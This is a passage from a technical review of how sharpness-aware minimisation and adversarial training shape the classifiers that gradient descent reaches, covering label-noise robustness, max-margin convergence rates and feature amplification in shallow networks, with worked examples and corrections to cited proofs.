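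Baek and colleagues also considered an extremely large ρ, for which every example pushes with strength close to 1, whatever its score. Each step then moves w along the average of yx. With balanced classes, this is the direction from one class average to the other, much like the average-digit classifier for 3s and 7s. As the data set grows, it approaches the best possible direction for this artificial problem. Ridge regression, which fits a linear model with an ℓ2 penalty, also approaches the direction of the average of yx as the penalty becomes very large. Baek and colleagues therefore suggested that SAM and weight decay regularise a linear model in similar ways.

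### Why one shared weight change does not help

Full-batch SAM computes a single perturbation v from the average gradient. Badly fitted examples contribute most to this average. Suppose two perpendicular inputs of length 1 have signed scores 3 and −3. The second example's gradient is 20 times as long as the first's, so v points almost entirely against the second example.

| Version of SAM | Score 3 falls to | Multiplier | Score −3 falls to | Multiplier |
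|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-SAM | 2.00 | 2.51 | −4.00 | 1.03 |
| Full-batch SAM | 2.95 | 1.05 | −4.00 | 1.03 |

The well-fitted example now gains 5% instead of 151%. Sharing v also weakens its effect on each score. With 500 mutually perpendicular inputs of equal length and equal scores, each score falls by only 1/√500, or about 1/22, as much as it would under 1-SAM.

Baek and colleagues found the same pattern on their artificial data. Full-batch SAM barely improved the best test accuracy unless they used an enormous ρ, such as the 100,000 in one plotted run. Even then, the gains came in the first few steps. By the end of training, full-batch SAM with a large ρ had reached a flatter solution (measured by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues) but with lower test accuracy, so flatness can't explain the benefit in this experiment.

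Luo and colleagues, in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, offer a more general explanation that also covers deep networks. For small steps, they show that full-batch SAM behaves approximately like training on

L(w) + ρ‖∇L(w)‖₂,

while 1-SAM replaces the second term with ρ times the average length of the individual gradients. When right and wrong labels push in opposite directions, their gradients largely cancel in ∇L(w), so the full-batch penalty can be small even though the individual gradients are long. The 1-SAM penalty counts every gradient in full. For groups of m examples, and a simplified SAM that does not rescale v to length ρ, the additional penalty is ρ/(2m) times the variance of the individual gradients, so it grows as the groups shrink.

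*Friendly Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2024) reports experimental evidence that this variation between examples matters. When SAM computes v from a small batch of data, one part of v follows the gradient for the whole training set and the rest is specific to that batch. Replacing the batch-specific part with one from a different random batch made deep networks generalise worse. Using only the batch-specific part improved on standard SAM's performance.

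### Wrong labels in deep networks

Foret and colleagues had already found that SAM works well when some training labels are wrong. They flipped some of the training labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and measured accuracy on a correctly labelled test set. Their baseline was stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient from a small random batch of training examples.

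| Labels flipped | SGD | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.8% | 95.1% |
| 40% | 68.8% | 93.4% |
| 60% | 48.2% | 90.5% |
| 80% | 26.2% | 77.9% |

Of the published methods for training with wrong labels that they listed, only one did better than SAM at every noise level.

SAM does not always outperform SGD when labels are noisy. *Adaptively Sampling-Reusing-Mixing Decomposed Gradients to Speed Up Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2025) reports that SAM did worse than SGD on CIFAR-100 with 80% of the labels flipped, and suggests that SAM had trouble converging. Foret and colleagues had halved ρ at that noise level for stability. *Gradient-Energy Guided Block-Wise Perturbations for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) also reports that SAM did worse than SGD in this setting. However, both papers give exactly the same figure for SGD on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise, 28.91%, so they may share baseline results,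 and the second paper may not independently confirm the first.

SAM does not prevent memorisation in deep networks either. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks with 60% wrong labels and found that SAM improved test error throughout training, but the networks eventually fitted the wrong labels too, so SAM also needed early stopping. With correct labels on CIFAR-100, networks that switched from SAM to ordinary training within the first 70% of the run generalised no better than networks that never used SAM, while switching to SAM near the end improved generalisation significantly. This difference in timing suggests that SAM's benefit on correctly labelled data has a different cause from the delay in memorising wrong labels.

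### Reweighting or the Jacobian?

In a deep network, as in a linear classifier, the gradient for each example is the strength of the push times the Jacobian, which describes how the output changes with each weight. In a linear classifier the Jacobian is fixed at x, but in a deep network it depends on the weights, so SAM alters both factors.

Baek and colleagues separated the two by applying the weight change to one factor at a time. They trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong and recorded the best test accuracy reached during training.

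| Training | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD | 52.48% |
| SAM's change to the strength only | 54.13% |
| SGD with a penalty on the last layer | 60.8% |
| SAM's change to the Jacobian only | 69.17% |
| Full 1-SAM | 69.47% |

The change to the Jacobian accounts for nearly all of the gain, although the reweighting from the linear analysis was also present: SAM increased the strength of correctly labelled examples by a larger factor than that of mislabelled ones. They found the same division in a two-layer linear network and a small two-layer nonlinear one. The reweighting described by the linear lemma therefore occurs in deep networks but contributes little to their accuracy, at least at ρ = 0.01. They chose this value because it worked best for full 1-SAM, so the comparison does not rule out a larger benefit from reweighting at a higher ρ.

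In a two-layer linear network, the change to the Jacobian adds terms to the update that shrink the hidden activations and the last layer's weights. The network's output is a·(Wx), where the matrix W turns the input x into hidden activations h = Wx and the last layer's weights, the vector a, combine them. The Jacobian for W contains a, and the Jacobian for a contains h. SAM's weight change replaces a with a minus a multiple of yh, and h with h minus a multiple of ya, where y is the label. The label cancels out of the added terms in the update, so they shrink h and a whatever the label is. Both effects are stronger for examples that the network fits badly.

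Both quantities also shrank in the deep network trained with SAM. Penalising them explicitly in SGD raised accuracy from 52.48% to 60.8%, about half of SAM's gain. The two-layer analysis therefore identifies an important part of the mechanism but leaves about half of the gain unexplained.

Baek and colleagues suggest that this shrinkage may itself reweight the examples indirectly. If the network's outputs stay small, correctly labelled examples keep a noticeable loss even after the network classifies them correctly, and the loss on wrongly labelled examples cannot grow very large. According to Baek and colleagues, Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued in a 2022 manuscript, *Understanding sharpness-aware minimization*, that the change in strength explains SAM's resistance to wrong labels in neural networks as well as in linear models. The two accounts disagree less than they first appear to,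 because the experiment counts against that direct explanation but leaves open whether the resistance ultimately comes from balancing the influence of right and wrong labels.

### Which parts of the gradient shrink

The reweighting argument leaves unclear why the model would memorise wrong labels more slowly, since 1-SAM strengthens the push from every example, including the wrongly labelled ones. Luong, Nguyen and Tran (2026) explain this in *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting* by looking at individual coordinates of the gradient.

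Suppose two examples of the same true class, one labelled correctly and one incorrectly, have the same value on some coordinate. They push that coordinate's weight in opposite directions. If their signed scores are 1 and −1, the strengths of these pushes are 0.27 and 0.73, a net push of 0.46 towards the wrong label. Under 1-SAM with C = 1, the strengths rise to 0.50 and 0.88. The correctly labelled example's strength rises more, so the net push falls to 0.38 and the weight moves towards the wrong label 18% more slowly.

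Luong and colleagues proved this for a linear model that has learned the true pattern and gives the two examples similar scores. They then looked for the effect in deep networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise. Compared with SGD, SAM shrank 35–45% of the gradient's coordinates without changing their signs. On those coordinates, the SGD gradient became more like the gradient from the mislabelled examples alone, and their cosine similarity peaked at about 0.7 (1 would mean the same direction).

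They also tested whether the shrinking matters by restoring those coordinates to their SGD values while leaving the rest of SAM's update unchanged. The network then memorised nearly 80% of the wrong labels by the end of training, compared with about 30% under SAM, while its accuracy on correctly labelled training examples stayed similar. Shrinking the same coordinates further had the opposite effect and, with 50% label noise, raised the best test accuracy from 61.2% to 66.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 88.8% to 90.6% on CIFAR-10. With correct labels, the extra shrinking made almost no difference.

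This is good evidence that the shrunken coordinates matter in deep networks, but the proof covers only linear models, where SAM can change nothing but the strength. In a deep network, a coordinate can also shrink because the Jacobian changes, so the findings are compatible with those of Baek and colleagues. Measuring which coordinates shrink when SAM changes only the Jacobian would connect the two accounts.

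The size of SAM's advantage also varies a lot between experiments. In one comparison by Luong and colleagues, on CIFAR-100 with 50% label noise, the best accuracy was 59.7% for SGD and 62.5% for SAM. This gap is much smaller than the 17 points that Baek and colleagues found. The experiments differ in several ways that could matter. Baek and colleagues used a separate weight change for each example and did not augment the data, while Luong and colleagues trained on randomly cropped and flipped images.

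Early stopping may be less important in large networks. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) reports experiments on networks trained to distinguish cats from dogs, where 20% of the training images were cars with random labels. Test accuracy eventually declined in small and shallow networks as they memorised the cars. In larger, deeper networks, it was highest after they had fitted every random label. This also happened when randomly labelled cats and dogs replaced the cars. The main experiments used a form of SGD, not SAM. If memorising wrong labels does little harm in such networks, delaying it should bring little benefit, and the linear explanation of SAM's advantage would apply mainly to smaller networks or noisier data.

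## Which classifier gradient descent reaches under adversarial training

When ε is below the margin, w grows without bound under adversarial training, as it does under ordinary training on separable data. The norm used to bound the attack determines the direction that w approaches. The number of steps needed to get close to that direction varies greatly.

### Why ordinary training finds the largest margin

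Each training example pushes w along yx. If some classifier u separates the data, every push has a positive component along u, so the pushes cannot sum to zero at any finite w. Soudry and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a small enough step still drives the total push to zero. This can happen only if every signed score grows without limit.

The exponential tail of the loss then determines the direction of w. Suppose two examples of the same length lie at distances 0.5 and 0.7 from the boundary. When w has length 10, their scores are 5 and 7, and the nearer example contributes e² ≈ 7 times as much to the gradient. At length 100 the factor is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Eventually almost all of the gradient comes from the nearest examples, the support vectors. If w tilts so that one support vector is closer to the boundary than the others, its contribution grows exponentially and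 turns w back. This leaves w as a sum of non-negative multiples of support vectors, all equally far from the boundary, and these conditions characterise the max-margin classifier.

Convergence is slow for the same reason. If the lowest score after t steps is ln t, the pushes have size about 1/t, and adding up 1/t over t steps gives ln t again. Soudry and colleagues make this precise:

w(t) = ŵ ln t + remainder,

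where ŵ is the max-margin classifier, scaled so that its lowest score is 1. For almost every data set the remainder stays bounded, so its share of w falls like 1/ln t, and halving the error in direction means squaring the number of steps. In exceptional data sets the remainder grows like ln ln t. This can happen when an example lies exactly at the margin but contributes nothing to the final sum of support vectors.

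The growth of w also explains why validation loss can rise while the number of errors falls. If the max-margin classifier gets even one validation example wrong, the loss on that example grows like ln t. Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a deep image network trained on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They recommend using validation error rather than loss to decide whether to stop training.

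### The same limit, reached sooner

An ℓ2 attack of size ε subtracts ε from every point's signed distance to the boundary. This lowers every classifier's margin by ε, so the same classifier still has the largest margin. Li and colleagues prove that when ε is smaller than the largest ℓ2 margin, γ, adversarial training converges to the same max-margin direction as ordinary training.

The attack can make gradient descent converge to the max-margin direction much faster. If the support vectors span the input space, the part of w perpendicular to that direction stays bounded, so the error in direction is roughly the length of that part divided by the length of w. The attack makes w grow faster because it moves the nearest examples to only γ − ε from the boundary, so w must be longer before their gradients become small.

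A single example at distance γ from the origin shows the size of the effect. With the exponential loss, a step size of 1 and time treated as continuous, the length of w after t steps is ln(1 + (γ − ε)²t)/(γ − ε). The table uses γ = 1 and 10,000 steps. Its last column shows what the error in direction would be if w also had a perpendicular part of length 1.

| ε | Length of w | Error in direction |
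|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 65 | 0.015 |
| 0.98 | 80 | 0.012 |
| 0.999 | 9.9 | 0.10 |

After T steps, w is longest when γ − ε is about 2/√T, and its length is then about 0.8√T. If ε is closer to γ than this, the attack cancels nearly all of the push along the max-margin direction and w barely grows.

Li and colleagues prove the general version. With γ − ε set to about 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, the error in direction after T steps is also about 1/√T, and the loss on the unaltered data falls roughly like exp(−√T). Under ordinary training, the error in direction falls like 1/ln T and the loss like 1/T. The exact value they give for γ − ε is slightly too small for their proof, because it makes their lower bound on the length of w negative. Increasing it by a factor of order √log T fixes this and introduces at most further logarithmic factors.

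Another experiment used four points in the plane with γ = 1, ε = 0.95 and 25,000 steps. Adversarial training approached the max-margin direction much faster than ordinary training, even though its step size was ten times smaller.

This speed-up is hard to exploit. Choosing ε well requires knowing γ to within about 1/√T, and if ε exceeds γ, the loss has a finite minimiser. For a fixed ε, the error still falls only like 1/ln t, though with a smaller constant. The speed-up comes from keeping the gradients large, and the attack isn't essential to this. Li and colleagues note that gradient descent with normalised gradients reaches a similar rate on clean data.

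### How many steps a given margin takes

In practice it may be enough to reach a margin of ε, so that no permitted change to a training example fools the classifier. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, compare how long different methods take to reach this margin under ℓ2 attacks.

Their simplest result concerns the perceptron, an old algorithm that adds yx to w whenever it meets a misclassified example. In the adversarial version, w changes only when the attacked example is misclassified, and the update uses the attacked input. Let every input have length at most 1. Each update then moves w by at least γ − ε along the max-margin direction, so after k updates w has length at least k(γ − ε). Each update also adds at most (1 + ε)² to the squared length of w, so the length is at most √k(1 + ε). The two bounds are compatible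 only if

k ≤ ((1 + ε)/(γ − ε))².

With γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the algorithm makes at most 121 updates before its classifier has a margin of at least ε. With ε = 0.19, the bound is 14,161.

Logistic regression behaves similarly. Charles and colleagues prove that gradient descent on attacked examples lowers the adversarial loss at a rate of about (ln t)²/t, where t is the number of steps. A misclassified attacked example has a logistic loss of at least ln 2, so once the average loss over n examples falls below (ln 2)/n, every attacked example is classified correctly. This takes a number of steps polynomial in n and 1/(γ − ε).

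Ordinary gradient descent can take exponentially many steps, because its margin may approach γ only at the rate 1/ln t. Charles and colleagues illustrate this with a single training example, x = (1, 0) with label +1, and initial weights w = (0, c). Ordinary training never changes the second weight, so the margin becomes large only when the first weight, which grows like ln t, outweighs the second. They state that the margin stays below ε for exp(c/(1 − ε)) steps, but this exponent is too large. The margin reaches ε when the first weight equals cε/√(1 − ε²), after roughly exp(cε/√(1 − ε²)) steps. For c = 10 and ε = 0.5, that is about 320 steps, whereas the printed formula gives 485 million.

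The corrected count is still exponential in c, but adversarial training needs far fewer steps from the same start. The attack penalises the length of w, so each step raises the first weight and shrinks the useless second one. With c = 10, ε = 0.5 and a step size of 1, the margin passes 0.5 after six steps.

Charles and colleagues found the same pattern in the Iris data set of flower measurements, where two of the species are separable with a margin of about 1.22. They trained with ε = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and each time the margin rose quickly to about ε and then grew slowly. Once the classifier labels all the attacked examples correctly, their gradients begin to shrink and the margin grows only at a logarithmic rate.

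### When the attack changes the limit

Under ℓ∞, the attack lowers each example's score by ε‖w‖₁, which depends on the direction of w as well as its length. A gradient step on an attacked example moves w in the direction yx − ε sign(w), and the earlier argument about support vectors applies to these attacked examples. Li and colleagues prove that if ε is below the largest possible ℓ∞ margin, w converges in direction to the robust max-margin classifier. They also show that, for some κ that depends on ε, this classifier minimises ‖w‖₂ + κ‖w‖₁ among those that give every unaltered example a score of at least 1. As ε approaches the largest possible margin, the robust max-margin classifier approaches one that attains that margin.

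The two points from Feng and Paudice, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labelled +1, show how the limit depends on ε. For ε up to 1/4, the first point alone determines the limit direction, which is (1/2 − ε, 1/4 − ε).

| ε in training | Limiting direction | ℓ2 margin | ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 0.559 | 0.417 |
| 0.1 | (8, 3) | 0.556 | 0.432 |
| 0.2 | (6, 1) | 0.534 | 0.464 |
| 0.25 | (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0.500 |

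The classifier that ordinary training converges to withstands ℓ∞ changes up to about 0.417. Adversarial training with ε = 1/4 raises this to 0.5, the maximum for any linear classifier here, but reduces the ℓ2 margin. All four classifiers withstand changes of 0.25, so measuring robust accuracy on the training points at the ε used in training would not distinguish them.

Li and colleagues' proof for ℓ∞ needs a step size that shrinks exponentially with the square root of the number of coordinates, which is far smaller than anything used in practice. Feng and Paudice proved that the limit is the same for any constant step size. One reason is that every attacked example has a component along the robust max-margin direction at least as large as the robust margin, so every step, however long, makes progress in that direction. The harder part of the proof bounds the component of w perpendicular to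 that direction by a multiple of ln ln t. The error in direction is then at most of order ln ln t/ln t, compared with 1/√(ln t) in Li and colleagues' analysis.

The two points with ε = 1/4 show that no better rate can hold for every data set. After the first step both weights stay positive, so the attack turns the points into (1/4, 0) and (1/4, 1/4), with scores w₁/4 and (w₁ + w₂)/4. Both examples increase w₁, but only the second increases w₂. Since w₁ grows like 4 ln t, each step increases w₂ by an amount proportional to e^(−w₂/4)/t. Summing these increases gives e^(w₂/4) ≈ ln t, up to a constant factor, so w₂ grows like 4 ln ln t.

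The ratio w₂/w₁ therefore tends to zero, but very slowly. Ignoring bounded terms, it is 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. A classifier with weights in the ratio 1 to 0.12 withstands ℓ∞ changes of 0.47, which is most of the way from 0.417 to 0.5.

This slow rate depends on the exact choice of ε. At ε = 1/4, the attack reduces the first point's second coordinate to zero, so nothing opposes the second point's push on w₂. This case is the adversarial counterpart of the exceptional data sets in ordinary training. At ε = 0.3, the attacked first point has a second coordinate of −0.05 and pushes w₂ in the opposite direction. For small steps, the two pushes balance at w₂ = 4 ln 4 ≈ 5.5, and the error in direction again falls like 1/ln t.

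### Refitting between attacks

All of these results assume that training recomputes the attack before every gradient step. Two analyses show how training can go wrong if it instead attacks the data, fits a new classifier completely, and repeats, even though this procedure appears more thorough.

Charles and colleagues keep every adversarial example generated so far and, in each round, choose any linear classifier that labels all of them and the original data correctly. Their data set has only two points, γv with label +1 and −γv with label −1, where v is a unit vector in d dimensions. They prove that, for any m up to ε, the margins of the chosen classifiers can stay at or below m for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with d.

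In the proof, let w and w′ be unit-length classifiers that both have margin m. The attack on w turns γv into γv − εw, and w′ still labels that point correctly if w·w′ is less than m/ε. An attack on one poor classifier therefore rules out only those that point in a fairly similar direction, and in high dimensions exponentially many others remain. The result assumes the worst possible choice of classifier in each round. A solver that picked the max-margin classifier for the original two points would finish in one round, so the result mainly shows that fitting every past adversarial example does not by itself guarantee a good margin.

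Balcan and colleagues study a version in which each round fully minimises the hinge loss with an ℓ2 penalty on only the latest attacked data. As described earlier, the weight on a coordinate with a small average can then change sign in every round.

They describe the procedure as a game in which the adversary picks the input changes and the learner picks w. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither side can do better by changing only its own. In the earlier example, a coordinate averages +0.1 for one label and −0.1 for the other, and ε is 0.25. At the equilibrium, the adversary shifts both averages by only 0.1, to zero, instead of reversing them with the full 0.25. The coordinate then carries no usable signal, so the learner gives it zero weight. With zero weight, no change to that coordinate affects the loss, so the adversary can't gain by choosing a different shift.

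Balcan and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists whenever the coordinates are independent given the label and have opposite averages for the two labels. Every equilibrium has the same w, which gives zero weight to each coordinate whose average is no larger than ε. Alternating between best responses can continue forever without reaching an equilibrium, because each response treats the other side's last move as fixed.

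Minimising the closed-form loss avoids the problem, because the attack in that formula changes with w. In the same example, a weight wⱼ contributes an average of 0.1wⱼ − 0.25|wⱼ| to the attacked score. This is negative whether wⱼ is positive or negative, so the best choice is zero, as at the equilibrium.

The difference was very large on an artificial data set. One coordinate matched the label 70% of the time, and each of the roughly 2,000 others had a mean of ±0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01. With ε = 0.02, the alternating procedure reached 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Minimising the closed form gave 70% on both measures, the highest accuracy possible from the one reliable coordinate.

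In an experiment on handwritten 0s and 1s with ε = 64/255, Balcan and colleagues also found that the alternating procedure produced a less robust classifier when it fitted each set of adversarial examples more thoroughly. With one gradient step per attack, the alternating procedure and the closed form had similar robust accuracy, because a single step on freshly attacked examples is also a step on the closed-form loss. One additional step per attack lowered the alternating procedure's robust accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and two additional steps lowered it by almost 20. With five steps per attack, robust accuracy after ten rounds was about 20% for the alternating procedure and about 80% for the closed form.

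### Small weights that never settle

Gradient descent on the closed form still produces a milder kind of sign-flipping. If ε is 1 and an example labelled +1 has a coordinate with value 0.01, the attack changes that value to −0.99 while the coordinate's weight is positive, so the next step lowers the weight. When the weight is negative, the attack changes the value to 1.01 instead, and the next step raises the weight. The robust max-margin classifier gives this coordinate zero weight, but steps of this size move the weight back and forth across zero.

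One such weight has little effect, but many together can outweigh everything else. Consider logistic regression with ε = 1 and a step size of 1 on a single example with label +1, a first coordinate of 2, and 100 other coordinates of 0.01 each.

| Step | First weight | Each small weight | Attacked score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1.38 | −0.37 | −35.8 | 35.8 |
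| 3 | 2.38 | 0.64 | −61.2 | 61.2 |
| 4 | 3.38 | −0.35 | −31.7 | 31.7 |
| 5 | 4.38 | 0.66 | −61.2 | 61.2 |

At step 5, the first weight alone would give an attacked score of 4.38 and a loss of about 0.01, but the 100 small weights lower that score by more than 65.

A smaller step size reduces the oscillation but also slows the growth of the first weight. Feng and Paudice used this conflict to prove a lower bound on the adversarial loss. For any ε below 2 and any number of steps T > 64/ε, they construct a robustly separable data set on which the loss after T steps exceeds a positive bound for every constant step size. The bound depends on ε but not on T.

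Their data set is again a single example. Its first coordinate is 2, and each of its other 16T⁴ coordinates is 1/(4T²). After T steps of size η, the first coordinate has added at most 4ηT to the attacked score. If η is small enough that the oscillation might be harmless, 4ηT is too small to bring the loss near zero. If η is larger, the other coordinates subtract at least ηεT²/2, which is more than eight times what the first coordinate can add, so the attacked example is still misclassified.

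In the case of small steps the proof guarantees only that the loss exceeds ln(1 + ε/192), or about 0.005 for ε = 1. The construction is also enormous, with 1.6 billion coordinates for a budget of 100 steps. It does not contradict convergence on a fixed data set, where Feng and Paudice show that the adversarial loss falls like 1/t up to logarithmic factors. What it rules out is a guarantee for all robustly separable data sets at once, even when their inputs have bounded length. (The example above always has length √5.)

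Charles and colleagues' bound gives such a guarantee for ℓ2 attacks, and it does not depend on the number of coordinates. The difference comes from the shapes of the two penalties. The ℓ2 norm of w has a kink only at the origin, which gradient descent leaves at the first step. The ℓ1 norm has a kink wherever any weight is zero, and the robust max-margin classifier sets the weights of weak coordinates to zero.

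On the same data set, the loss also rises infinitely often, though the rises become smaller as the loss falls and the pushes weaken. By contrast, Feng and Paudice restate a 2024 result by Wu, Bartlett and colleagues on ordinary logistic regression with a large constant step size. There the loss may rise and fall at first, but after some point it never rises again. Choosing a step size proportional to the number of steps T can reduce the final loss from about 1/T to about 1/T². Feng and Paudice's theorem rules out any comparable guarantee for ℓ∞ adversarial training with constant steps, but it does not cover step sizes that decay during training.

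## Which classifier sharpness-aware minimisation reaches

Adversarial training can change the direction that w approaches because the effect of an input attack grows in proportion to the size of w. SAM perturbs the weights by a fixed amount, and this does not affect the final direction in a plain linear classifier. With a second layer, SAM can reach a different classifier than gradient descent does, or take far longer to reach the same one.

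### One layer

Moon and colleagues prove that on almost every separable data set, SAM with the logistic loss converges to the same ℓ2 max-margin classifier as gradient descent. This holds for any ρ, any starting point, and both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions of SAM.

The proof relies on the shift in each score being bounded. If every input has length at most R, an ℓ2 weight change of size ρ shifts each score by at most ρR. An ℓ∞ change of the same size can be √d times as long, so its bound is √d times as large. As w lengthens, the gaps between the scores of near and far examples grow without limit and eventually far exceed any fixed shift.

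Suppose two examples lie at distances 0.5 and 0.7 from the boundary and have lengths 1 and 3. When w has length 10, 1-SAM with ρ = 1 lowers their scores from 5 and 7 to 4, which removes the nearer example's greater influence on training. When w has length 100, it lowers the scores from 50 and 70 to 49 and 67, and the nearer example's loss is still about 66 million times the other's.

Moon and colleagues write w(t) as ŵ ln t plus a remainder, as Soudry and colleagues did for gradient descent, and bound the remainder by a multiple of √(ln t). This bound is enough to determine the limit, but the guaranteed convergence rate is slower than the one that follows from the bounded remainder in ordinary training. The printed proof has a small gap because it allows SAM's multiplier on an example's push to fall to zero, where the bound fails. The gap can be closed, because the multiplier stays above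 a positive constant while the example's score is positive, and an example with a negative score has a strong push anyway.

With a single training example, every update points along yx, so SAM moves w along the same straight line as gradient descent, but faster.

### A second layer and a threshold

In a two-layer diagonal linear network, the weight on coordinate j is βⱼ = aⱼbⱼ. Gradient descent on such a network already has a different implicit bias. According to earlier work cited by Moon and colleagues, if β converges in direction, it converges to the direction of the classifier with the largest ℓ∞ margin, which they call the ℓ1 max-margin classifier after the norm that measures its weights. For the single example μ = (1, 2) with label +1, gradient descent converges to the direction (1, 2) with one layer and (0, 1) with two.

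SAM's effect now depends on the size of each weight. Suppose both layers start with the same positive weights, so that aⱼ = bⱼ = wⱼ throughout training. The ℓ∞ version of SAM lowers every weight by ρ before it computes the gradient. The gradient for aⱼ is then proportional to bⱼ − ρ, so if bⱼ is smaller than ρ, the step reduces aⱼ instead of increasing it.

Moon and colleagues study this process in continuous time, as if the steps were infinitely small. They also rescale time to remove a factor that all the coordinates share, which changes the speed along the path but not the path itself. For positive weights this gives

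dwⱼ/dt = μⱼ(wⱼ − ρ).

The gap between wⱼ and ρ therefore grows exponentially in whichever direction it starts. A weight that starts above ρ grows forever, one that starts below ρ falls to zero and stays there, and one that starts exactly at ρ never moves. Among the coordinates that start above ρ, the one with the largest μⱼ eventually dominates. If all start below ρ, the whole classifier falls to zero.

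Let ρ = 1 and let both layers start with weights (1.5, 0.5). The table shows β, the product of the two layers. Because time is rescaled differently for each method, the table compares the paths but not how long each method takes.

| Rescaled time | β under gradient descent | β under ℓ∞-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2.25, 0.25) | (2.25, 0.25) |
| 0.35 | (4.5, 1.0) | (2.9, 0) |
| 1 | (16.6, 13.6) | (5.6, 0) |
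| 2 | (123, 745) | (22, 0) |

Gradient descent starts with most of its weight on the smaller coordinate and then shifts it to the larger one. SAM drives the weight on the larger coordinate to zero, so its classifier tends to (1, 0).

Moon and colleagues do not measure robustness, but we can infer it from the dual-norm rule, which gives the ℓ∞ distance from μ to the boundary as β·μ divided by ‖β‖₁. This distance is 2 for the direction (0, 1) and 1 for (1, 0), so SAM halves the classifier's ℓ∞ robustness at μ in this example. For the one-layer limit, (1, 2), the distance is 5/3.

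With L > 2 layers, SAM can select a smaller coordinate of μ even when every weight starts above ρ. It selects the coordinate with the largest initial value of μⱼ(wⱼ − ρ)^(L−2). For example, take three layers with μ = (1, 2), initial weights (2.2, 1.5) and ρ = 1. The values are 1.2 and 1.0, so SAM selects the smaller coordinate. Gradient descent corresponds to ρ = 0, which gives 2.2 and 3.0, so it selects the larger one.

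### The smallest coordinates first

The more common ℓ2 version of SAM has a gentler effect. It divides the gradient by its length, so that the weight change always has length ρ. In the two-layer network this lowers wⱼ by ρμⱼwⱼ/n, where n = √(2 Σ μₖ²wₖ²) is the length of the gradient without the factor that all coordinates share. Moon and colleagues show that βⱼ then grows at the rate

rⱼ = 2μⱼ(1 − ρμⱼ/n).

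When the weights are large, n is large too, and the rate is close to gradient descent's 2μⱼ, which is highest for the coordinate with the largest μⱼ. When the weights are small, the correction can outweigh this advantage. The rate then peaks for coordinates with μⱼ near n/(2ρ), and coordinates with μⱼ above n/ρ shrink. As n grows, the peak moves from coordinates with small μⱼ to those with large μⱼ. Moon and colleagues call this sequential feature amplification.

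This depends on dividing by the gradient's length. Small weights make the gradient short, but normalisation rescales the weight change to length ρ, which is large compared with the weights. Without normalisation, the bracket would be 1 − ρsμⱼ, where s is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. With positive weights, s is below 1/2, so if ρ is less than 1 divided by the largest μⱼ, the largest coordinate grows fastest however small the weights are.

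Suppose μ = (1, 2), ρ = 1, and all weights start at the same value α. The classifier provably collapses to zero when α is below 0.32, and the larger coordinate grows fastest from the start when α is above 0.95. At α = 0.6, a result in the paper guarantees that the limit is (0, 1), but solving the equations numerically shows that the path there is indirect.

| Rescaled time | β under ℓ2-SAM | Training loss |
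|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.36, 0.36) | 0.29 |
| 1 | (0.96, 0.34) | 0.18 |
| 2 | (3.4, 0.96) | 0.005 |
| 3.16 | (24, 24) | below 10⁻³⁰ |

The weight on the smaller coordinate rises to about 3.8 times the weight on the larger one. Moon and colleagues prove a lower bound that guarantees a ratio of at least 1.6 here. The weight on the larger coordinate catches up only at time 3.16 on the rescaled clock. In ordinary training with a step size of 1, this would take more than 10²⁰ steps, because the gradients almost vanish along with the loss. Stopping at a loss of 0.005 gives a classifier that withstands an ℓ∞ change of 1.22, compared with 1.71 for gradient descent from the same start at the same loss.

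The infinite-time limit hides all this because SAM's total effect on each coordinate is finite. Integrating the growth rate gives

βⱼ(t) = βⱼ(0) exp(2μⱼt − 2ρμⱼ²I(t)),

where I(t) is the integral of 1/n up to time t. Once the weights grow, n grows exponentially and I(t) levels off, while 2μⱼt keeps increasing and eventually gives the largest coordinate the lead. Moon and colleagues prove that ℓ2-SAM tends to the classifier with the largest ℓ∞ margin on general separable data too, if the layers start equal, the loss goes to zero and β settles on a direction.

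How long the small coordinates stay ahead depends on the scale of ρ. Dividing both ρ and the initial weights by 10 produces the same path with every βⱼ 100 times smaller. The two coordinates then draw level at a score of about 0.73 instead of 73, when the loss is still 0.39 and training is far from finished.

### Tests on more data and other networks

The exact results for two or more layers mostly apply to continuous time and a single training example. With several examples, the gradients become too complicated for the same analysis, so Moon and colleagues tested those cases by simulation. They drew 100 points from two clusters centred on (1, 2) and (−1, −2), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate, and trained with discrete steps. The ℓ∞ version of SAM again selected coordinates according to their starting weights. In similar tests with more coordinates, the ℓ2 version still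 moved from small coordinates to large ones. With discrete steps, however, collapsing weights can hover near zero without reaching it.

In the main single-example test of ℓ2-SAM, μ was (4, 5, 6, 7, 8), ρ was 1 and every weight started at 0.4. The position of the largest weight in β moved through all five coordinates in order. By the formula above, the weight on the smallest coordinate of μ initially grows at a rate of 3.9, while the weight on the largest shrinks at a rate of 0.4. The position can also move backwards at first, as it did for one starting scale when μ had coordinates from 1 to 12. It went from the fourth coordinate down to the first, then back up towards the twelfth.

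This order is visible in the loss, which stays nearly flat while SAM amplifies the small coordinates and drops quickly once SAM starts amplifying the large ones. The printed settings for this experiment (μ = (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6), initial weights of 0.35 and ρ = 0.1) cannot be right, because the paper's theorem implies that SAM would then prioritise the largest coordinate throughout. The value of ρ appears to have been swapped with that of a similar run in the appendix.

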